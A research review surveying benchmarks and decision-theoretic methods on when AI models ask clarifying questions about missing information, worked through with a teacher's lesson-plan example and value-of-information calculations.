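Each incomplete problem in *QuestBench* lacks one necessary fact, and the model must choose from a list a question that would supply it. The problems are logic puzzles about an imaginary person called Alice, planning problems with stacks of blocks, and school maths in words or equations. Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, chose correctly for 98% of the maths equations and 91% of the word problems, but for only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the block problems.

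The size of the problems probably explains much of this. A maths problem has 3.5 variables on average, a logic puzzle 38 and a block problem 46. A conventional program searching up to ten steps deep found the right question for 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the block problems. Finding the gap in these puzzles is itself a reasoning problem, whereas in Huang and colleagues' data the same two parts of the form are missing every time. With a lesson plan, the difficulty is more in guessing what the particular teacher cares about.

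Li and colleagues also tested whether models choose bad questions simply because they can't solve the problem. They kept only the problems that a model could solve with the missing fact restored. GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing questions rose from 24% to 33% on the block problems but stayed at 27% on the logic puzzles. They conclude that reasoning ability may be necessary but not sufficient for asking good questions. The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because each puzzle's answer is true or false and a model had to solve only one of possibly several restored versions, so many lucky guesses would pass. For GPT-4o, the filter removed none of the 1,150 puzzles.

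*QuestBench* supplies the questions. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *From Passive to Active Reasoning*, made models write their own. Their benchmark, AR-Bench, consists of three games with 25 rounds each:

- questioning five suspects to identify a murderer
- asking yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story
- finding a four-digit number, with no repeated digits, from feedback on how many digits are correct and how many are in the wrong place

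In the number game, GPT-4o found only 35% of the numbers. The game is close to the blank-prompt case, because the prompt rules out none of the 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible numbers. GPT-4o received plenty of information during play but often failed to use it, and it misunderstood the feedback in 61% of the games it lost. Allowing more rounds did not help much either. Increasing the limit from 25 to 100 raised the success rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 8% to 18%.

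AR-Bench also scores partial progress. If the secret number is 4271, a guess of 4127 has one digit in the right place and three in the wrong places, which earns (1 + 3 × ½) / 4 = 0.625. In the two word games, the score is the share of a list of key questions that the conversation has answered, much like a writing checklist. After 25 rounds, GPT-4o scored 51% in the murder cases and 44% in the strange stories. Across all the models, scores rose by an average of 7.7 points between rounds 5 and 10 but only 2.5 between rounds 20 and 25.

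The strange stories show that a reasoning answer can be as hard to check as an essay. Zhou and colleagues scored the final explanation by how many characters it shared with the correct one. The right characters in a random order would get full marks under this score, so *BALAR* (2026), which reuses the puzzles, instead checks whether the two explanations mean the same thing.

These models are now old. The more recent results in *MIRA-Math* separate two ways of failing that a single accuracy figure would mix up. There are 2,310 problems, each with one fact missing, and a second model holds that fact. It gives the fact only in response to a request that matches it. "What is the missing value of *a*(1)?" would work, for example, but a general plea for help would not. The solvers got these results without seeing worked examples first:

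| Model | Never obtained the fact | Obtained it but answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 18.7% | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.0% | 11.1% | 68.9% |
| Grok-4.20 | 23.1% | 26.6% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 38.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.3% | 54.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 57.4% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at obtaining the fact but only fourth at answering. The models other than Llama obtained the fact in 77% to 87% of problems, but their accuracy ranged from 25% to 74%, so most of the difference between them is in the mathematics. The two strongest models rarely went wrong once they had the fact, but around two thirds of their failures came from never obtaining it. In some of those cases, the second model, which decides whether a request matches, may have misjudged the request.

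The solvers in MIRA-Math know they may ask for missing information. Models seem to do much worse when nothing suggests that a problem is incomplete. Tong and colleagues wrote 274 problems that look complete but lack necessary information. In one, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29, and the model has to say how many she got right. The original version gave five points for a correct answer and took away two for a wrong one, so the answer was seven. The altered version mentions that answers add or subtract points but omits the values, which a typical bad response invents.

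Of the nine models Tong and colleagues tested, GPT-5 scored highest, at 20 out of 100. A model would score higher by openly stating an assumption every time. The exact figure needs some caution because GPT-5's reported scores for six kinds of gap are all below 12, which is hard to reconcile with an overall score of 20. GPT-5 was also the judge, although human experts agreed with about 98% of its labels on a sample of its own answers.

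Training on complete problems may be part of the cause. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared open models trained for long reasoning with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The gap between how well a model answered and how well it abstained was larger in the reasoning versions. These needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but then kept reasoning, often to a definite answer instead of abstaining.

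All the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the 83 people in the same study. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable" for every question. The models had to state without being asked that something was missing, although their instructions warned that something might be.

Tong and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models only on solvable problems. The score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 37 to 65 on a maths competition but fell from 23 to 9 on problems with missing premises. The fall didn't occur in every model, as a Llama model's missing-premise score rose from 3 to 6. Problems with one checkable answer are convenient for training, but training only on those gives a model no examples where it should stop and ask, which could explain the fall.

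### Documents, code and maths with the same kind of user

Huang and colleagues cite *COLLABLLM* for reasoning tasks, and it also tests writing. Wu and colleagues built three environments in which GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the assistant learns about only through the conversation. They compared an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, and versions trained to consider how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. The last column gives the version that Wu and colleagues use for their headline comparison.

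| Environment | The user's hidden goal | Score | Ordinary model | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One of 100 articles from the website Medium | Overlap with the article's wording (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code | One of 600 programming problems | Share of programs that pass tests | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Maths | One of 200 problems from the hardest level of a standard set | Share of correct answers | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

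All three environments, including the maths one, are partially observable in the sense that Huang and colleagues use for their own work. The test with real people was also about writing documents. This considerably weakens the contrast between unobservable reasoning tasks and partially observable writing tasks.

The results by task can't support a ranking of how much learning to collaborate helps with writing, code and maths. Compared with the model told to ask, the trained model scored 5% higher on documents, 18% higher on code and 32% higher on maths. (The paper's headline improvement of 18.5% is the average of these three.) But a 5% increase in overlap in wording isn't comparable to a 32% increase in correct answers, and the maths gain amounts to eight extra problems out of 200. A version trained with a different method, PPO, had gains of 10%, 27% and 4% in the same order, which puts maths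 last.

Scoring with BLEU also makes the document environment less like ordinary writing. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference, here the original article, so each writing task in effect has one right answer, like an arithmetic problem. AR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark, gives a detective partial credit for each key question, much as a checklist would for a piece of writing. The experimenter's choice of score therefore partly determines whether a task has one right answer or many, and whether partial success counts.

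### How far the distinction holds

The distinction between unobservable reasoning tasks and partially observable writing tasks mostly does not describe what the assistant can observe. Complete maths problems are fully observable, and problems with a missing premise are partially observable in the same way as an incomplete request for a lesson plan. *COLLABLLM* and Huang and colleagues' work differ in how they define and score a good document, not in whether their environments are unobservable or partially observable.

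Reasoning tasks differ from writing tasks mainly because the problem itself determines which fact is missing. The assistant can work out what it needs, ask for it, and know when to stop. In a writing task, the user decides what is relevant and what is good enough, and another user with the same prompt may decide differently. Results on missing premises are therefore decent evidence of whether a model can locate a gap, ask a precise question and use the reply, but much weaker evidence of whether it can judge what a user would want to be asked about.

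Many ordinary requests contain both kinds of gap. Suppose the teacher wants a letter to parents about a museum trip, including the cost per child, but forgets to give the price of the coach. Skill at writing letters can't supply that figure, and an invented £9 would be worse than a blank space. Once the assistant has the price and the number of children, it can calculate the cost. The teacher also hasn't said how formal the letter should be or whether to mention packed lunches. Here a sensible guess would give her a letter she could send after changing a line or two at most.

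## What do current assistants do when information is missing?

Current assistants mostly guess. VagueBench's test set has 250 complete queries, each with an intent-vague and a fully vague version. Zhang and colleagues gave the vague versions to seven models without telling them to ask questions, then used another model to classify each first reply as a question or an answer.

One fully vague query in the benchmark is "Palo Alto Japanese food". The user wants a restaurant near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a head and preferably with a private room. An assistant could learn all of this by asking, but the models rarely asked on queries like this one. The coverage columns show the benchmark's F1 score for the final answers.

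| Model | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague | Coverage, intent-vague | Coverage, fully vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.50 | 0.35 |

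The highest rates, 8.8% and 10.8%, are 22 and 27 queries out of 250. Zhang and colleagues find no consistent benefit from model size. Among the four open models, the rate rises only slightly with size, from two intent-vague queries for Llama to five for a model about fifteen times as large.

A low ask rate isn't necessarily bad. The measure has only two categories, so a reply that states its assumptions or offers options for different readings still counts as an answer. Such a reply may be good enough in an ordinary chat, because the user can correct a wrong guess in the next message. Coverage is a better measure of whether guessing works, and it falls as queries lose information. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete queries, 0.49 on intent-vague ones and 0.38 on fully vague ones. The three closed models asked only slightly more often than the open ones but scored much higher on fully vague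 queries, so they seem to be better at guessing.

### Telling a model to ask

Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a prompt that encouraged questions, which made it more willing to ask but not much better at telling when it needed to. Its ask rate rose from 1.6% to 38.4% on intent-vague queries, where the user's goal was unclear, and from 2.0% to 47.2% on fully vague ones. But it also rose from 1.6% to 42.8% on complete queries, so the prompted model asked more often on complete queries than on intent-vague ones.

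The questions helped most on fully vague queries, where coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.50. On intent-vague queries it rose only from 0.49 to 0.52. Coverage on complete queries barely changed, at 0.59, but that score doesn't measure the time users spend answering needless questions. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, still did slightly better on fully vague queries, at 0.53, while asking about only one in nine of them and guessing on the rest.

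These results provide little evidence about writing tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew the test set from a pool of queries in which 49.1% were requests for advice or analysis, 31.3% were requests for information, and only 4.4% were requests to create something. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about eleven creative or generation tasks. The ask rates may not apply to writing, because people who want advice can often use a general answer, but a teacher who gets the wrong sort of lesson plan has to rewrite it.

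### Identifying hidden goals

A different test checks whether models can work out what a user has left unsaid. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, begin with a user who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month on a credit card. Instead, it pays immediately from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

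The experiments use planning problems, such as stacking blocks or directing a rover to take pictures. Each model received an incomplete list of the user's goals, the plan that the user expected, and two descriptions of the starting situation, one accurate and one reflecting the user's mistaken beliefs. It then had to list all the goals. The plan helps identify the missing goals. For example, if it includes calibrating a camera for a certain target, the user probably wants a picture of that target.

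None of the four models, which had between 24 and 70 billion parameters, asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence that they avoid asking, because the prompts asked for the list of goals in a single reply. Their answers were often incomplete. The best result came from Qwen3.5-27B, which gave exactly the right list 52% of the time on the rover problems. On a set of satellite problems, it did so 12% of the time and Gemma-4-26B did so 4% of the time.

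Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, which were answered by another model that had been given the true goals. Gemma's success on the block problems rose from 13% to 42%, but Qwen's on the rover problems fell from 52% to 37%. One likely reason is that the models started adding goals the user didn't have. Averaged over the five types of problem, Qwen did this in 11% of its answers before asking questions and 36% afterwards.

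The simulated user caused some of the problems. It sometimes listed every goal outright, which left the model nothing to infer, and sometimes gave false information, such as that the incomplete list was exhaustive. The experiment shows that asking can make results worse, but not how often the questions, the answers or the model's use of them were at fault.

### Interviewing a client about a website

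Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *REQELICITGYM*, tested the quality of models' questions separately from their willingness to ask them. They told seven models to interview a simulated client who wants a website. The client's opening request averages 22 words. It might mention searching for stocks and generating reports without saying how the search works or what goes in a report. The 101 projects average 6.3 hidden requirements each. The model asks one question per turn and can stop at any time, with a limit of 20 turns.

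Even under instructions to interview, the models missed most of what the client wanted:

| Model | Average turns | Hidden requirements found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% |

GPT-5.2 almost always used every turn and still found less than one requirement per project on average. When Jin and colleagues let it reason before each question, its interviews shrank to about eight turns but its score fell only to 11%, so the other twelve questions had helped very little. With the same change, DeepSeek's interviews became half as long, and the share of requirements it found fell more, from 32% to 19%.

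The models were much worse at some topics than others. DeepSeek found 48% of the requirements about how visitors use the site and 46% of those about content, but only 1% of those about visual style. No other model did better on style, which accounts for roughly a third of all the requirements. Colours and layout seem obvious things for a web designer to ask about. The simulated client withheld preferences too rarely to explain a score near zero. When Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews with real people, it failed to disclose a requirement in only about 13% of the cases where the person had disclosed one. The low style scores are a bad sign for writing tasks, where tone and format matter a great deal and the model can't deduce them from the subject.

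### Long tasks with a tool for asking

On long tasks with missing details, some models ask the user nearly every time. *LHAW* gives software agents 285 such tasks and a tool called "ask_user". Pu and colleagues made the tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover using many software tools (MCP-Atlas), office work (TheAgentCompany) and fixing code (SWE-Bench Pro). Each agent attempted each task three times, and a task counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

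The table shows the agents' results on the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks. The gain is the rise in the percentage of tasks solved when the tool was available, and the last column is that gain divided by the total number of questions.

| Model | Runs with a question | Solved without asking | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 32 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 32 | 0.17 |
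| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 31 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 21 | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same amount from asking questions, but Sonnet gained more than twice as much per question. In 20 of the 100 tasks, agents could reliably infer the missing detail, and GPT-5.2 must have asked in most of those runs too. Among runs with at least one question, a model that judged the conversations flagged needless questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's runs and 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's.

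A high gain per question doesn't mean a model asks the right amount, though. Gemini 3 Flash gained about twice as much per question as GPT-5.2 but solved fewer tasks, 65% against 74%. A model that asks only about the most obvious gaps will have a good average and leave other gaps unfilled. The average can also come from only a few questions. On the office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question in the study, 0.24, but it asked questions in only 18% of runs. Its total gain was 4.8 points, or about four tasks out of 85.

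The models differed most on code. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet had the best score without help, 79%, perhaps because it inferred more from the code. But it solved 96% of the original tasks with full instructions, so it was still missing useful information.

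Telling a model whether the user is available also changes how often it asks questions. Sonnet asked 186 questions on the MCP-Atlas tasks under the standard instructions. It asked 266 when told that the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Its gain on the tasks' intermediate checks was 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one, so the busy user spent less time answering questions but got worse work.

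### Does training reward immediate answers?

The usual explanation for why assistants ask few questions in chat is post-training. In this stage, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it to behave as an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human annotators compare or rate replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

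Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, set out an early version of the argument. Let *θ* be the user's goal, *q* the request, *a* the assistant's reply and *U* the value of the reply to the user. Post-training then looks for a policy π, a way of choosing replies, that does well on

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,q)\sim\text{lab}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,U(\theta,q,a)\,]$$

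Users would be better off with a policy that does well on

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,[\,U(\theta,q,[a,o]^{*},a)\,]$$

where [*a*, *o*]\* stands for the earlier replies and the user's responses to them. The first formula differs from the second in two ways. Its goals and requests come from the annotators' setting ("lab"), and annotators may misjudge what a user wants or like longer answers than users do. It also values a single reply, so a question gets no credit for the better answer it makes possible later.

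In a hypothetical example, annotators give a plain lesson plan 6 out of 10 and a question about its format 3, because the question contains no plan. If the teacher's reply leads to a plan worth 9, and the effort of answering takes away 1 point, asking is worth 8 to her. Training on single replies would still teach the model to write the plain plan.

Herlihy and colleagues called this a conjecture. They found that GPT-4 mostly answered incomplete requests directly or hedged with a long reply covering many possibilities, as the conjecture predicts. But they didn't compare models trained on different kinds of ratings, so other causes could explain this pattern. They also estimated that over 23% of a sample of 600 real requests lacked critical information. Zhang and colleagues more recently estimated that over half did, based on 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant.

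VagueBench fits the conjecture, since models from five developers all answer far more often than they ask. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue, from the effect of their prompt, that the ability to ask "resides in the pretrained weights" and that post-training suppresses it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because Qwen3.5-27B had already been through post-training when they prompted it, and they report no test of a model that hadn't. The prompt also mostly made the model more willing to ask, whether or not the request was complete.

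Another of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that single-reply training isn't the only cause. *COLLABLLM*'s training method rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which should correct the problem that Herlihy and colleagues describe, but on VagueBench it raised Llama 3.1 8B's ask rates only from 0.8% and 1.2% to 3.2% and 4.4%. The training used documents, code and maths, so the habit of asking may not have transferred to general queries. Zhang and colleagues' own method, DialogGRPO, directly rewards useful questions on such queries and raised the rates far more.

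Tong and colleagues found that training on solvable maths problems made one small model worse at handling missing premises. This is probably the closest thing to direct evidence that training can discourage caution about missing information. But a second model improved slightly, and the training rewarded correct answers, with no annotators involved.

*LHAW* is the hardest result to reconcile with a general reluctance to ask, because GPT-5.2 has also been through post-training and it asked in 81% to 97% of runs. In chat, its successor GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to about 1.6% of intent-vague queries. Both the tasks and the models differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a tool named "ask_user" is a strong hint that questions are welcome, and a chat window has no such hint. Training seems to have taught models different habits for different settings rather than made them unwilling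 to ask. The website interviews suggest a separate problem, since those models were told to ask and still missed most of what mattered.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish instructions on when models should ask questions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version discusses the risk that an assistant misunderstands a task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

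*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists rules from an earlier version of the spec, including "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". This is a guideline, the category with the least authority, which the context of a conversation can implicitly override. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI puts more weight on independence for agents, expecting them to fill in missing details themselves while taking care over effects on the real world. GPT-5.2 did nearly the opposite in *LHAW*.

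Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, January 2026) to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But the document also lists asking more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault, along with needless warnings and moralising.

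Neither company says how much uncertainty justifies a question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 90% of VagueBench's fully vague queries straight away. But the benchmark's two human judges, who also saw the complete queries, thought all 50 of the vague ones they read warranted a question. "Help me work on this article" seems clearly ambiguous. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

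Askell and Carlsmith also mention standards that users might not bring up even if asked about their goals, such as keeping to the programming language a project already uses. Similarly, a teacher might not mention her usual lesson format when asked broadly about her aims, so the assistant has to infer it or know enough about lesson plans to ask about it specifically.

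## How should an agent decide whether a question is worth asking?

Telling a model to ask questions "as appropriate" doesn't specify when a question is appropriate. Decision theory gives a more exact rule, which is that an agent should ask when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden of getting the answer. Decision theorists call this expected improvement the value of information.

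Ronald Howard set out the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966) with the example of a company bidding for a construction contract that goes to the lowest bidder. To work out what knowing the lowest rival bid is worth, the company considers each figure it might learn, finds its best bid in each case and averages the profits. It then subtracts the profit it can expect from its best bid without the information, and the difference is the most it should pay to find out.

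For an assistant, let *U*(*a*, θ) be the worth of a piece of work *a* to a user who wants θ, and let *o* be the user's answer to a question. The value of the question is then

$$\text{VoI} = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(a,\theta)\mid o\,]\Big] - \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(a,\theta)\,]$$

The first term is the best expected result after the answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The second is the best expected result now.

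Suppose the teacher has asked for "a plan", and the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she wants it to cover one lesson and a 0.4 probability that she wants it to cover the half-term, about six weeks. Assume for illustration that a plan of the right length is worth 1 to her and a plan of the wrong length is worth 0.3, because she could reuse parts of it.

| The assistant writes | She wants one lesson (0.6) | She wants a half-term plan (0.4) | Expected result |
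|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson | 1 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| A half-term plan | 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is the single lesson, with an expected result of 0.72. If it asks which she wants and gets a clear answer, the result is 1 either way, so the answer raises the expected result by 0.28. If the effort of reading the question and replying lowers the result by 0.10, the assistant should still ask, because 0.90 is better than 0.72.

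With two options like this, the value of information is the chance of guessing wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, here 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If asking loses 0.10, it is worthwhile unless the assistant is at least 86% sure which plan she wants. The assistant's probabilities therefore don't need to be very accurate, since it would make the same decision if it put the single lesson at 0.5 or 0.8.

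Subtracting the cost works only if the value and the cost are in the same units. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility, which the formula above measures, from the buying price, the most that someone should pay for the information. Its results are a reason not to use the increase in utility to compare information across different decisions when people's attitudes to risk matter. This is a small problem when comparing two questions about one lesson plan, but a larger one when a developer wants a single threshold for all users and tasks.

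### Can an answer make the result worse?

Before costs, the value of information can't be negative, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. If it planned to write the single lesson and does so whatever the teacher says, its expected result is still 0.72. Choosing the best plan after each answer must do at least as well as this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(a,\theta)\mid o\,]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\mathbb{E}[\,U(a,\theta)\mid o\,]\Big] = \max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\,U(a,\theta)\,]$$

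A question is worth nothing if no possible answer would change what the assistant does. It is worth less if the assistant might misread the answer. If the assistant misreads the teacher's reply one time in five, following the reply gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 on average. That is 0.14 more than the 0.72 it could get without asking, and half the gain it would get if it always understood her. If it understood her only 60% of the time, following the reply would also give 0.72, so the question would be worth nothing.

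*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states the conditions for the proof. The assistant must update its belief by Bayes' rule, the question must change only what the assistant knows, and the assistant must be able to choose from the same options afterwards. Language models don't reliably meet these conditions. In Sikes and Sreedharan's planning problems, one model did worse when it could ask questions. The simulated user's answers were unreliable, but an ideal reasoner would have allowed for that.

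Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) identify an exception that doesn't depend on careless reasoning. When people cannot attach exact probabilities to outcomes, which economists call ambiguity, information may have negative value, depending on their attitude to ambiguity. This could matter for assistants, since nobody can say exactly how likely a teacher is to want a half-term plan. But when a question does harm, the more common reason seems to be that the assistant uses the answer poorly.

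### Why the most informative question may not be worth asking

A popular alternative is to ask the question with the greatest expected information gain. This measures how much the answer should reduce uncertainty, using entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\log_2 b(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{EIG} = H(b) - \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[H(b_o)\big]$$

Here *b* is the belief before the answer and *b*ₒ is the belief after it. Entropy is zero when the assistant is certain. With two possibilities, it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equally likely.

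Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether the teacher wants the page upright or sideways. It considers both equally likely, and the loss to her from a wrong choice is 0.02, roughly the trouble of changing a setting.

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information | Cost of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lesson or a half-term plan? | 0.97 bits | 0.28 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Upright or sideways? | 1 bit | 0.01 | 0.10 | No |

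The layout question carries slightly more information but is worth 28 times less. An assistant that chose questions by information gain would ask it first.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is the special case of value of information in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability the assistant gives to the user's true intent. Information gain is therefore the right measure if the job is to identify what the user wants, as in a game of guessing a four-digit number, but the wrong one if the job is to produce something useful. For example, most facts about what a teacher wants hardly affect whether she will accept a lesson plan.

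A practical advantage of information gain is that the assistant doesn't need to predict how good its work will be. If those predictions are bad enough, reducing uncertainty may be the safer aim.

### From a calendar program to assistance games

Researchers applied expected utility to software assistants long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings in Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability *p* that they wanted to make an appointment. It could then wait, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the appointment itself.

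Each option has one utility if the user wants an appointment and another if not. The expected utility of filling it in, for example, is

$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

With made-up utilities:

| Option | Appointment wanted | Appointment unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 − 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |

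LookOut should wait if *p* is below 0.25, fill in the appointment if *p* is above 0.75, and ask in between. These thresholds depend on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task. If that lowered the window's utility from 0.2 to 0, the upper threshold would rise to 0.8. Users could also set the thresholds themselves.

Horvitz also recommends doing less but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't determine which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week. Similarly, an assistant unsure how long a plan should be could write the opening lesson, which the teacher needs either way.

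In LookOut, a designer or user supplies the utility of asking as a number. The value-of-information calculation instead derives it from what the assistant would do with each answer. This takes more work but also shows which question to ask.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) extended the calculation to a series of questions. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which assigns a value to each possible outcome and doesn't change during the conversation. The actions are questions, each with its own penalty, and final decisions, which end the process. Each answer has some probability of being wrong.

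An agent should consider series of questions because two questions can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. Suppose the assistant could write a general maths lesson worth 0.6, or tailor the lesson to whether the class has tablets and whether the children work in pairs. A tailored lesson is worth 1 if the assistant has both facts right and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. The tailored lesson then has an expected value of 0.25 before any questions and 0.5 after one answer. Both are below 0.6, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead would judge every question worthless. With both answers, the tailored lesson is worth 1, or 0.80 after subtracting 0.10 for each question, which is still more than the general lesson.

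Boutilier addresses this by valuing each question partly by the questions that could follow it. Standard methods can't compute these values exactly, even when utilities are numerical, because there are infinitely many possible utility functions, so he approximates them. The problem is even harder when the user's wishes and the assistant's questions can be any sentences.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a broader framework, which researchers now call an assistance game, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a machine are players with the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine does best by helping the person, so it must learn what they want from what they say and do.

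Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the framework to conversations. The state consists of the outside world and everything the two players have written so far. The user opens with a request and the players take turns. Their shared reward is

$$R = G(s,\theta) - C(a^{\text{user}}, a^{\text{agent}})$$

*G* is the value of the final result *s* to a user with intent θ, counted only when the conversation ends. *C* is the user's trouble in reading questions, writing replies and receiving the wrong work. Because the assistant shares this burden, it has a reason not to ask about the page layout.

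An assistance game also lets the user do more than answer questions. The teacher can reject a draft, explain what is wrong with it, or stop when she is satisfied. But calculating the assistant's best move requires a model of how she behaves, and fixing that model turns the game back into a POMDP. The quality of the assistant's decisions is then limited by the accuracy of the model.

### Asking first or drafting first

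Earlier methods for asking clarifying questions generally assume that the conversation ends when the assistant delivers its work. In practice, a teacher who gets a single lesson when she wanted a half-term plan can write back.

Suppose that correcting a wrong draft costs her *c*, including the time she spends reading it, and that the second draft is always right. If the assistant drafts the single lesson immediately, there is a 60% chance that she needs to do nothing more and a 40% chance that she has to correct it. The two approaches are worth

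$$\text{draft first: } 1 - 0.4c \qquad\qquad \text{ask first: } 1 - 0.10 = 0.90$$

Drafting first is better while *c* is below 0.25. She would have to answer a question every time but correct a draft only when it is wrong, so drafting first is better until a correction is two and a half times as much trouble as an answer. If the assistant were 90% sure that she wanted one lesson, a correction could be up to ten times as much trouble.

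This is a decent argument for guessing in ordinary chat, where a draft takes seconds and a correction takes one line. It doesn't apply to actions the user can't undo, such as emailing thirty parents. It is also weaker for long drafts, because the teacher might have to read six weeks of lessons to discover that they are based on the wrong textbook.

The argument also assumes that the user notices the mistake. A teacher will notice if a plan is five weeks too short, but she may not notice that the assistant has misunderstood which children need extra help. If she catches only half of the wrong drafts, and each one she misses is worth 0.3, drafting first is worth 0.86 even when corrections take no effort, so asking is better. In this example, drafting first can be better only if she catches at least 64% of wrong drafts.

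### How REVOIR makes the calculation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a method called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning) that makes these comparisons with an ordinary language model, without further training. In their question-answering experiments it works as follows:

1. The model writes five guesses at what the user wants, in plain sentences. It then scores each guess from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the scores to add up to one. If the only guesses were a single lesson and a half-term plan, scores of 6 and 4 would become weights of 0.6 and 0.4.
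2. The model drafts an answer and judges how well it would serve a user with each of the intents. The weighted average, less any cost, is the value of acting now. For the single lesson it would be 0.72.
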